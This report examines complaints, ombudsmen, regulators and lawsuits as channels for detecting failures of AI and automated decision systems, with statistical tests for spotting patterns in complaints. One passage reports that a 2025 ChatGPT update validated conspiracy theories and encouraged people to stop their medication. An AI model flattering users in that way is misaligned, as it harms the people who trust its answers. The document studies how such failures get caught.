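# Complaints and Lawsuits by Affected People as a Way to Detect AI Failures

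## What it means for a complaint or lawsuit to reveal an AI failure

Companies and public bodies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a job interview or an insurance payout. When the software treats someone wrongly, that person can complain to the organisation that runs it, go to a regulator or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints), support a complaint by a consumer group, or sue. The law provides these routes mainly to put things right for the individual, but they also produce information about how a system behaved towards real people. Now and then, a complaint is the first sign that the system is faulty.

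An automated decision system is software, from a short list of rules to a machine-learning model, that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. An AI failure is an error, bias or unsafe behaviour of such a system, or of any other AI system, that harms people or breaks the law. Refusing an applicant is not a failure if the system correctly applied a lawful rule. The developer builds the system, the operator uses it on people, and an affected person is anyone it acts on, whether or not they chose to use it. A channel is a way for an affected person's experience to reach someone who can investigate.

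### Finding a failure and exposing one

Suppose an insurer buys claims software that rejects every claim from customers with names like O'Neill or D'Angelo, because it cannot match surnames containing an apostrophe to policy records. Neither the insurer nor the developer knows this until a customer complains and a clerk remembers two similar names from the same week. The developer then repairs the matching. The complaint revealed the failure because the people responsible learned of it as a result.

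Now suppose the insurer's analysts reported two years ago that the software undervalues older cars, and managers left it running. A customer sues over a low payment, the customer's lawyers obtain the analysts' memo, and a newspaper prints it. The lawsuit exposes the failure to outsiders, but people inside the company already know about it.

Finding an unknown failure and exposing one that insiders already knew about call for different remedies. If complaints mostly find failures, they catch problems that testing before release missed. If they mostly expose what insiders knew, a duty to report known faults, or better protection for whistleblowers, might bring out the same facts sooner and prevent the harm in between.

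In one real case, users' complaints largely revealed a problem that OpenAI had not already identified. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, in the third week of April 2025. Users soon complained online that the chatbot validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April.

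### From harm to correction

Eight things normally have to happen before one person's bad experience leads to a better system.

1. The person notices a harm. A customer sees a rejected claim, but a jobseeker whom a tool silently filtered out may see nothing at all.
2. The person suspects the system. Many decision letters do not mention software, and the customer may blame a clerk.
3. The person complains or sues. Only a fraction do, and the fraction varies a great deal.
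4. Someone records the complaint with enough detail to be useful later. "Claim rejected, resolved by phone" loses the apostrophe.
5. Someone sees a pattern across complaints.
6. Someone obtains evidence of the cause, such as logs, code, test results or internal messages.
7. A court or authority confirms the failure, or the operator concedes it.
8. The operator or developer changes the system or stops using it. Paying the one customer who complained does not count.

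Losses compound along this chain. If each of its eight steps happened half the time, independently of the others, only one failure in 256 would be corrected. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a channel can look adequate at every step and still miss nearly all failures.

Recording complaints does not ensure that anyone looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps a public database of complaints against banks and passes each one to the company, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation prompted by patterns in the database, although academic researchers who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends. Because the bureau's process handles each complaint individually, finding patterns is left to outsiders.

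Some cases skip steps. For example, a single claimant with a good lawyer can obtain evidence before anyone has seen a pattern. The ChatGPT episode had no formal register of complaints, and Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes and reposts on Twitter served as one, because OpenAI could see from them how many people had met the same behaviour. They call this lucky, since the fault produced funny and alarming posts. A fault that affected a small group in a dull way would not have spread.

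### The channels compared

| Channel | Who may use it | Cost to the person | Power to compel evidence | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the operator | Usually any customer or claimant | Free | None, though the operator already holds the evidence | Individual correction, refund or refusal |
| Data-protection authority (the regulator that enforces privacy law) | Anyone whose personal data the system uses | Free | Yes: can demand information and inspect | A reply or informal settlement; less often an order or fine |
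| Ombudsman | People dealing with the bodies it covers, usually after complaining to the body itself | Usually free | Often can require documents | A report with recommendations, usually not binding |
| Group complaint | A consumer or campaign group, for named people or in the public interest | Free or cheap for individuals; the group pays | None of its own; depends on the regulator or court that receives it | Publicity, and sometimes an investigation |
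| Lawsuit | A person with an injury the law recognises | High, unless a lawyer takes a share of the award or a group funds the case | Strong in the United States, narrower in most other countries | Settlement or dismissal; less often a judgment |
| Market surveillance authority (EU AI Act, Article 85) | Any person or organisation, harmed or not | Free | Yes: documents, access to the system, inspections | Too new to have a usual result |

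Cheap ways to complain are mostly weak. A free complaint desk is run by the organisation with the most to lose from a finding of fault. Dai and colleagues describe the same trade-off for reporting schemes in general. An operator that collects reports about its own system has the fullest information and can fix the fault directly, but it may ignore what it learns. An outside body knows little beyond the reports and cannot change the system, but it can bring legal pressure or press attention.

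### The right to complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on sale meet EU rules (current wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Act does not require complainants to have a specific interest, meaning a personal stake. A researcher or campaign group can therefore complain about a system that has not affected them.

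The right to complain under Article 85 is still limited. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but the article sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

In 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable, postponing much of the law that a complainant would want to invoke but not Article 85 itself. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance briefing, 2 August 2026 remained the starting date for provisions that were not yet in force and that the amendments did not postpone, and Article 85 is one of these. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays the rules on "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products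 such as medical devices.

A person can complain today about a practice that the Act bans outright, or about a chatbot whose provider fails to make clear that it is a machine. A complaint that a hiring tool breaks the high-risk rules would be premature, because those rules do not apply yet. They will cover systems already in use before they take effect only if the design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare ministry could therefore run a faulty risk-scoring tool for years without breaching the high-risk rules, though privacy and discrimination law would still apply.

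Where to send a complaint depends on the system. The European Commission's AI Office alone oversees AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, including the big chatbots, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. There are some exceptions for the first group. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* takes complaints about these systems in any official EU language. It requires a name, contact details, the country of the incident and a detailed description, and it excludes complaints about the duties that apply to developers of general-purpose models. Complaints about other systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring software, go to a national authority. Member states had to designate their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list held contact points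 for eight of the 27 in March 2026.

The strongest feature of the new route is that someone who could never afford a lawsuit can prompt the AI Office to compel evidence, though the office decides whether to act. Under the 2026 amendments, after receiving an Article 85 complaint, the office may demand information, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, enter premises and copy data, even before it opens a formal investigation.

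### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to oversee federal agencies, which correspond to inspecting and waiting for complaints. As Magazinnik (2020) explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, in police-patrol oversight Congress itself looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings, which takes a lot of resources. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agencies, through access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court and help with acting together.

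McCubbins and Schwartz assume that members of Congress want credit and want to avoid blame, and that agencies act as Congress's agents. Under these assumptions, members will prefer alarms to patrols, because alarms let them spend effort only where constituents care and leave the monitoring to others. They conclude that agencies are far more accountable than the scarcity of patrols suggests.

The fire-alarm vocabulary is easy to apply to AI, with a regulator in place of Congress, an operator in place of the agency, and affected people to pull the alarm. The argument's conclusion applies less well. Politicians seeking re-election need to hear loud grievances but lose no votes by missing quiet ones, whereas someone trying to find out which AI systems are failing needs to hear both. The argument explains why legislators like complaint systems, but not how many faults those systems catch.

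Magazinnik adds an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter that agencies move first and can shape procedures to suit themselves. AI operators can do the same, since they write the complaint form, choose its categories and decide how long to keep the logs. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe a split between scholars who think that legislators who delegate have in effect abdicated and scholars who assume that oversight solves the problem. Whether oversight works for AI systems also has to be settled by looking at cases.

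### Why rely on affected people at all

The argument for doing so has three premises.

Affected people encounter the system in circumstances its developer did not think to test, and they know things about their own lives that its records get wrong. Dai and colleagues cite research on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users spot problems using their background and knowledge of a particular setting. People can spot errors they are able to check, such as a wrong income figure. They are much less able to detect bias, because a rejected applicant sees one rejection and not the rate at which the system rejects people like them. In one study that Dai and colleagues cite, participants were unsure whether what they had seen counted as harm without knowing how others had fared.

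Affected people have a motive to complain because they were the ones harmed. But the motive depends on the size of the loss, so a fault that harms many people slightly gives none of them much reason to complain. The same motive also leads people to complain about correct decisions.

Finally, courts can compel disclosure. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argues that litigation can be "information-forcing" because it can bring out facts about secretive companies that regulators can then use. But a defendant may avoid disclosure, as in her example of *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit over ChatGPT's output. A federal court ordered OpenAI to name the members of its corporate entities so that the court could check whether it had jurisdiction. OpenAI instead gave up its attempt to move the case to federal court, and the information stayed private. Solow-Niederman also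 warns that the early suits over generative AI came largely from well-resourced authors, artists and companies, whose interests may differ from those of other affected people.

If all three premises hold, a regulator can save its inspections for places where complaints and lawsuits are unlikely. When people cannot tell that a system has harmed them, courts cannot help, however powerful they are, because nobody sues.

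### Four dates and four measures

The following sections give four dates for each case, where the record supplies them: when the operator first used the system on people, when someone first complained or sued, when a court, regulator, ombudsman or the operator itself confirmed the failure, and when the operator stopped or corrected the system.

The gaps between the four dates show where delays occurred. A long wait before the first complaint suggests that people could not see the harm or did not know whom to blame. A long wait between complaint and confirmation means the institution was slow or the operator resisted, and continued use of the system after confirmation suggests weak enforcement. For the ChatGPT update, all four dates fall within about a week. Some cases lack a date. For example, if an operator settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, there may be no confirmation, and the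 case then shows only that confirmation took at least as long as the lawsuit lasted.

*Detection delay* is the time from an AI system's first use on people to official confirmation of the fault. It includes any period in which insiders knew and kept quiet, so a long delay does not by itself prove that the fault was hard to spot.

*Coverage* is the share of real failures that a channel reveals. It is the most important measure and the hardest to obtain, because nobody has a list of all the failures. *Law as a Lamppost* (Freilich, 2025) explains how people misread legal data when they forget that the data are incomplete. For example, US officials use workers' compensation records to set safety priorities, which directs money away from independent contractors, whose injuries nobody systematically records. Complaint counts can mislead in the same way, because an operator with an easy complaint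 form may look worse than one that hides its form.

A *false alarm* is a complaint, or a pattern of complaints, that turns out not to reflect a failure. If 40 systems are faulty and a channel raises 30 alarms, of which 10 are real, its coverage is 25 per cent and two-thirds of its alarms are false. A regulator that investigates on weaker evidence will usually raise both figures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an investigation costs and how serious the missed failures are.

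The last measure is whether the complaint or lawsuit found an unknown fault or exposed one that someone at the developer or operator, or a regulator, already knew about. The test is whether any internal record from before the case began shows that they knew. Outsiders often see such records only after a lawsuit or an official inquiry, so a case that looks like a discovery when the first complaint arrives may turn out, years later, to have been an exposure.

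## Estimating how many affected people will complain

Most people harmed by a faulty system never complain. Anyone who uses complaints to look for AI failures needs a rough idea of how much of the harm gets reported and which of the people harmed don't complain.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to dispute into steps. *Naming* means recognising that an experience was harmful. *Blaming* means holding a person or organisation responsible and believing that something could be done about it. *Claiming* means asking that person or organisation for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they began to see it as a problem, and moved to blaming when they held the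 employer or the manufacturer responsible.

Only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes. Most of the rest drop out early, because people don't see the experience as harmful, blame nobody, or complain to friends but never to whoever was responsible. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that naming, or recognizing that an experience was harmful, may be the critical step. They also doubt that waiving court fees or setting up small-claims courts makes access to justice more equal. These reforms help people who already have a dispute, so if inequality affects who gets that far, they may make it worse.

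*The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* (Hammerslev) draws on 572 later articles that use the framework and describes a less orderly process, in which people go back and forth between the steps. A news story about a faulty system can lead people to reinterpret a refusal they accepted a year earlier. Complaints may then rise sharply even though the system has not changed.

### A formula for recorded complaints

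For an automated decision system, naming becomes noticing a harm and blaming becomes suspecting the system. The operator adds a loss of its own when staff fail to log a complaint. This gives a formula:

recorded complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share who suspect the system × share who complain × share whose complaint is logged

The table shows a hypothetical case in which a system wrongly refuses 100,000 people. The shares are all invented, and each applies only to the people left after the previous step.

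| Step | Share | People left | Recorded complaints if this share alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | – | 100,000 | – |
| Notice a harm | 20% | 20,000 | 1,250 |
| Suspect the system | 25% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Complain | 10% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Have the complaint logged | 50% | 250 | 500 |

The record ends up with 250 complaints, or 0.25 per cent of the people harmed. This estimate is fragile because it is the product of four shares, so errors in them multiply. If all four shares were half as large, there would be about 16 complaints, and if all four were twice as large, there would be 4,000.

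An investigator can measure some of these quantities. Re-deciding a random sample of refusals by hand allows the investigator to estimate the number of people harmed. Similarly, Felstiner and colleagues suggest that a researcher could use loan documents to identify house buyers with unfair contracts, whether or not the buyers had noticed anything. To show how to estimate how many people notice a harm, they imagine a population in which radiation exposure will give 30 per cent of people cancer but only 10 per cent know they are ill, so one sick person in three has noticed. They warn that asking people about symptoms can make them notice, so an interviewer should record what refused applicants already believe before describing the system to them. Comparing a sample of calls and emails with the complaint log gives the share of complaints that are logged.

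Logging is usually the easiest step to improve, because the operator can do it without persuading any affected person to act. Perfect logging would only double the total in the example, but better records can also make up for customers not suspecting the software. If the operator records which system made each decision and copies that into the complaint file, a complaint from a customer who blames a clerk can still be counted towards a pattern of complaints about the system.

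A simpler form also increases complaints, though only modestly. In October 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, cut its online fraud-reporting form from seven steps to two and let people start by describing what happened. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared complaints just before and after the change. Completed online complaints rose by 28 per cent in the following month, and more of them named the company involved. The site had no more visitors than before, so the increase came from people who would previously have given up partway through. An increase of that size would raise the number of complaints in the example from 250 to 320.

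The formula counts only people whom the system wronged, but a real complaint file also holds objections to correct decisions. If the same system rightly refused another 900,000 people and one in 1,000 of them had a complaint logged, the file would hold 900 mistaken complaints beside the 250 sound ones. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by using the *report-to-incidence ratio*, which is all reports divided by all true cases of harm. In the example it is 1.15 per cent. An investigator cannot work out the ratio from the reports alone, so anyone running statistical tests on complaints must assume how much it differs between groups.

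### Measured complaint rates

Complaint rates can be measured unusually well in consumer fraud, because investigators sometimes obtain the company's own list of customers. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Raval, an FTC economist, matched the lists from nine completed consumer-protection cases to complaints in Consumer Sentinel. This database pools reports to US public agencies and to the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that take complaints about companies.

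Complaint rates varied about four-hundredfold. In one case, 12.3 million people lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and 0.35 in every 1,000 complained. In another, 1,801 people lost about $2,800 each, and 144 in every 1,000 complained. At those two rates, 250 complaints could mean more than 700,000 victims or about 1,700. The rate was below 8 per 1,000 in all five cases with average losses of about $110 or less, and above 28 per 1,000 in the four cases with losses of $500 or more, so an investigator should know the typical loss before estimating the number harmed.

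Even these rates may be too high for fraud in general. The authorities had already acted against every company Raval studied, and the statistical analysis required at least 150 complaints per case, so the sample excluded frauds that drew almost no complaints.

Complaint rates also varied by area. Raval compared the make-up of the postcode areas where victims and complainants lived, allowing for income, education, age and other differences. As the Black share of an area's population rose from zero to 100 per cent, complaints per victim fell by 61 per cent. For the Hispanic share, the fall was 43 per cent. These figures compare areas, so they do not show that a Black victim is less likely to complain than a white neighbour.

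Raval then tested some explanations for the gap. It did not shrink when losses ran to thousands of dollars. Losses that large give people a strong reason to find out whether they were cheated and where to complain, so not knowing these things does not explain the gap. Distrust of government did not explain it either, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed the same pattern. Raval favors the explanation that people in these areas have less trust in society generally. Consistent with this, Grosz and Raval found that the redesigned FTC form did not close the gap, and that complaints from Black and Latino consumers rose slightly less than those from white and Asian consumers.

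With the correction, a regulator would see a much larger difference between areas. Heavily Black areas made only slightly more complaints per head than areas with few Black residents. After Raval weighted the complaints for the likelihood that victims in each area complain, the implied rate of fraud in heavily Black areas was more than three times the rate in areas with few Black residents.

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45 per cent of victims had complained to someone beyond family and friends. Thirty per cent had complained to the seller or manufacturer, about 12 per cent to a bank, card company or other payment service, and fewer than 3 per cent to any government body. If people affected by AI failures behave similarly, operators will hear from at least ten times as many of them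 as regulators do, and a regulator that waits for complaints will see only a small part of those that operators receive.

Anderson found that better-educated victims complained more. Latino victims complained less, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. This does not fit well with Raval's results. One possible reason is that Anderson counted complaints victims remembered making to anyone, whereas Raval counted only those that reached an official database. The groups may differ mainly in how likely they are to complain to an official body.

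Complaint rates could well be lower for AI failures than for fraud. Most fraud victims can see money leave their account, but someone wrongly refused a flat or a job by an AI system has no similar loss to see.

### People who never learn that software was involved

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. An innocent person arrested after a wrong match notices the harm at once but often has no reason to suspect the software.

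The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) is based on records requests to more than 100 US police departments, 30 of which supplied arrest reports covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or a colleague. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention facial recognition in written reports.

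Miami's police kept the most useful records. They ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, and told about 6 per cent of the people arrested that they had used the software. That percentage is the formula's share of people who could suspect the system. It is approximate because the reporters could not reach everyone, and police said they had sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding a suspect's social media pages. The county's chief public defender, whose office represented many of these people, did not know how many of its clients the software had identified. Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after they saw the findings.

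Police can also receive a wrong match without being told that it came from facial recognition software. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. According to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had produced the name, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. The police did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant, and Williams learned of it later.

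In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that represents several of the people arrested, counted 15 known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Its list of states did not include Kentucky, so a Kentucky case in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) brings the total to at least 16. The Federation of American Scientists gave a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026 in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Any such tally leaves out people who never learned why the police picked them, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the software leads to wrongful arrests.

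Even the known cases took a long time to become complaints. The ACLU sent letters to three Maryland police departments on Williams's behalf in 2026, nearly five years after her arrest. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 for a crime committed more than 300 miles from his home, and he sued in June 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the Kentucky case, was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and his suit has a 2026 case number.

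Prosecutors dropped the charges against all three, but that did not resolve questions about how police had used the software. In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case refused to dismiss the suit. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he broke the law.

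A complaint can eventually change police practice, as one did in Detroit. Police there wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face match in January 2020, and the ACLU sued on his behalf in 2021. Under the settlement, officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. While the suit was pending, in February 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another face match.

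Rejected job and rental applicants are even less able to recognize an error than people wrongly accused of a crime, because they rarely know whether they were the better candidate. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a US case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job-discrimination law, could prove the bias because it could compare results across many applicants. The company settled for $365,000. Some applicants do sue, as in the cases over Workday's hiring software and SafeRent's tenant scores, but only those who found out about a problem can do so.

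Court records can be misleading about what stops people from complaining. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, the main obstacle was a lack of access to evidence in 74 per cent of cases and not knowing why the decision was made in only 7 per cent. Stewart warns against concluding that secrecy about reasons is a minor problem, because people who do not know why a decision went against them may never start a case.

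### Duties to tell people

Some laws require an organisation to tell people why it turned them down. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender, employer or landlord that rejects someone because of a credit or background report must say so and name the company that supplied the report. The person can then dispute errors in the report. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Neither law requires an employer to explain a rejection if it ranks applicants with its own software, without an outside report.

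These notices help people spot wrong facts, such as a debt they never had, but they are much less useful for detecting a bad model. In Stewart's example, an applicant refused for "insufficient credit history" cannot check how the lender assessed that history or how it treated similar applicants, so she cannot tell whether the refusal was wrong.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers the software itself. A person can ask the operator for a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

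It is unclear when people can start to use the right to an explanation under Article 86. The 2026 postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as the right to complain under Article 85 has. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring or credit-scoring software as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. An operator can therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation until then.

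Article 86 mainly helps people who already suspect that software was involved, because they must ask for the explanation. The Act also requires operators to tell people, without being asked, when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty would help more in finding failures, but it is among the postponed rules. Until it applies, people may learn about the system by requesting their own personal data.

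The evidence that notices raise complaint rates is indirect. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave The Washington Post records showing that they had disclosed every use of facial recognition since 2022, when a state law began to require disclosure. A legal duty can evidently make an organisation tell people that it used AI, although the newspaper found that in other places with disclosure rules, police either rarely used the technology or did not disclose it. The Arvada records do not show whether more people then challenged their arrests.

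Anderson's surveys suggest that people are more likely to complain about problems they can easily see. Sixty-one per cent of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy complained to someone, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of people who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. An unexpected charge appears on a statement, but the customer of a dishonest repairer may never learn that the repair was worthless. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much notifying people would increase complaints.

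Where the law does not yet require a notice, an operator could test its effect by adding one to a random half of its refusal letters for a few months. It could then compare how many people in each half complain and how many of the complaints turn out to be justified. The second comparison matters because a notice may prompt people to complain about correct refusals as well as wrong ones.

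## Finding a pattern in individual complaints

A loan applicant who complains about a refusal may have run into a faulty system or may have been a poor risk, and one complaint is not enough to tell which. Even a thousand complaints may not be enough, because a large lender that decides every case correctly will still refuse thousands of applicants, so an investigator needs something to compare the complaints with.

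An investigator can compare a group's share of complaints with its share of the people affected by a system. Suppose that people over 60 make up 10 per cent of a lender's applicants but 25 per cent of its complainants. That gap could easily be chance if there were 20 complaints, but not if there were 2,000. With the larger number, the investigator can then ask whether the system is harming older applicants or whether they are just more likely to complain. Dai and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a statistical test that an investigator can run while complaints are still arriving.

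### Comparing shares

The investigator starts by listing the groups to check. Groups may overlap, so the list could include women, over-60s, and women over 60. A group's *base share* is its share of all the people on whom the system acted, and its *complaint share* is its share of the complaints. Its *over-representation* is its complaint share divided by its base share, which is 2.5 for the over-60s above. The test flags groups whose over-representation is above a limit, β (beta), that the investigator chooses.

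Each group's share of the people a system affects has to come from outside the complaint file, usually from the operator's records or official statistics. The complaints must also show which group each person belongs to, and many complaint forms don't ask. Postcodes can sometimes be used instead. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used the postcodes in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to sort them by how educated and how urban each area was.

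People can be grouped by more than demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. People affected by an AI system could similarly be grouped by the software version that handled their case or the language they applied in.

### What over-representation implies about harm

To infer harm from over-representation in complaints, an investigator has to account for the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports per true case of harm.

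If a group makes up 10 per cent of applicants and 25 per cent of complaints, its members complain at 2.5 times the average rate. A group's complaint rate equals its rate of harm multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio. The same is true of the whole population, so dividing one by the other gives:

over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average report-to-incidence ratio)

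Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group over-reports by at most a factor of *b*, and the test shows that its over-representation is at least β, then its relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, relative risk is at least 1.4, so the system harms members of the group at least 40 per cent more often than average.

An investigator who wants to detect a relative risk of 1.2 and believes that no group over-reports by more than 25 per cent should set β at 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

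The test's main weakness is that the investigator has to assume a value for *b*. The result also protects only against over-reporting, not under-reporting. If a system harms a group twice as often as average, but the group's report-to-incidence ratio is 40 per cent of the average, its over-representation is 0.8 (2 × 0.4) and the test will never flag the group. Raval's fraud data showed gaps in complaint rates of about this size between areas, so the test could easily miss the people who most need it. An investigator with a separate estimate of complaint rates, like Raval's, can correct for this.

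Over-representation can also roughly indicate what share of a group the system harmed. Suppose harmed members complain at twice the population's average rate, and unharmed members complain at the average rate. If the group as a whole complains at 1.5 times the average, half of its members were harmed, because 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2.

### When to raise the alarm

Investigators want to check the numbers every week, but an ordinary significance test is designed to be run once. If they repeat it often enough, they will eventually get a false alarm about a fair system. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which can be run after every complaint. The investigator sets α (alpha), the highest acceptable chance that the test will ever wrongly flag a group. Dai and colleagues use α = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

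Their first method, the *sequential Z-test*, counts the complaints from each group and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. After *t* complaints in total, the threshold is:

*t* × β × base share + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*K* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ α))

Here *K* is the number of groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The term before the plus sign is the expected number of complaints from a group exactly at the limit. The term after it allows for chance. This allowance grows more slowly than the number of complaints, so a real gap eventually exceeds it.

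The *finite-sample* version sets *C* to ½, and its guarantee holds for any number of complaints. The *asymptotic* version uses a smaller *C* that depends on the group's size. It raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few complaints, so Dai and colleagues let it raise alarms only after at least 25 or 50 complaints.

The *betting-style test* tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one pound and, before each complaint arrives, bets that it will come from the group in question. A rule adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier complaints. The odds are fair for a group exactly at the limit. If the group is at or below the limit, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning one pound into 100 is at most one in 100. Reaching 100 pounds is therefore strong evidence that the group is above the limit.

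Checking more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of groups. With ten groups and α = 0.1, each group has a 1 per cent limit on false alarms, and the gambler has to reach 100 pounds instead of ten.

### A worked example

A lender might check ten groups, with α = 0.1 and β = 1.5. One group makes up 10 per cent of applicants but files 25 per cent of complaints. Its limit is 15 per cent of complaints, 1.5 times its share of applicants, so it files about ten more of every 100 complaints than the limit allows.

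The finite-sample Z-test raises an alarm when this excess reaches the allowance for chance, which happens at about 486 complaints. By then the group has sent about 122 of them, 49 more than the 73 expected at the limit, and the allowance is also 49. If 0.25 per cent of harmed people have a complaint logged, as in the earlier hypothetical case, the system has harmed about 194,000 people before the alarm. At the highest rate that Raval measured, 144 complaints per 1,000 victims, it would have harmed about 3,400.

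The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances. The figures for the betting test assume ideal betting from the first complaint onward, so a real test would need more complaints.

| Case | Complaints before alarm, finite-sample Z-test | People harmed by then, at 0.25% | Complaints before alarm, betting test with ideal bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 486 | 194,000 | 136 |
| 100 groups instead of 10 | 608 | 243,000 | 204 |
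| Group sends 20% of complaints instead of 25% | 2,014 | 806,000 | 510 |
| Group is 1% of applicants and 2.5% of complaints | 53,600 | 21 million | 1,630 |

Checking ten times as many groups has little downside, so there is no strong reason to keep the list short. Small groups are the main difficulty. A group of 1 per cent with the same over-representation takes about 110 times as many complaints to flag with the finite-sample Z-test, because that test makes the same allowance for chance whatever the group's size. The betting test adapts to small groups, so it is the better choice for them.

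### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database that takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers ran the tests on the reports in the order they arrived and checked 29 groups defined by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports needed and the date in 2021.

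| Limit (β) | Asymptotic Z-test | Betting-style test | Finite-sample Z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |

The problem took longer to flag in boys aged 12 to 17, from 8 May to 6 June, partly because regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May. In reality, doctors first noticed the problem through individual cases, and only later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

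The result is encouraging, but it makes the method look better than it is for two reasons. The researchers already knew to search for myocarditis, although they point out that the early case reports could have prompted the same search. The order of the reports also helped. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and set β at 2, the finite-sample test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in only about 20 of the shuffles, and the betting test did so in about 80.

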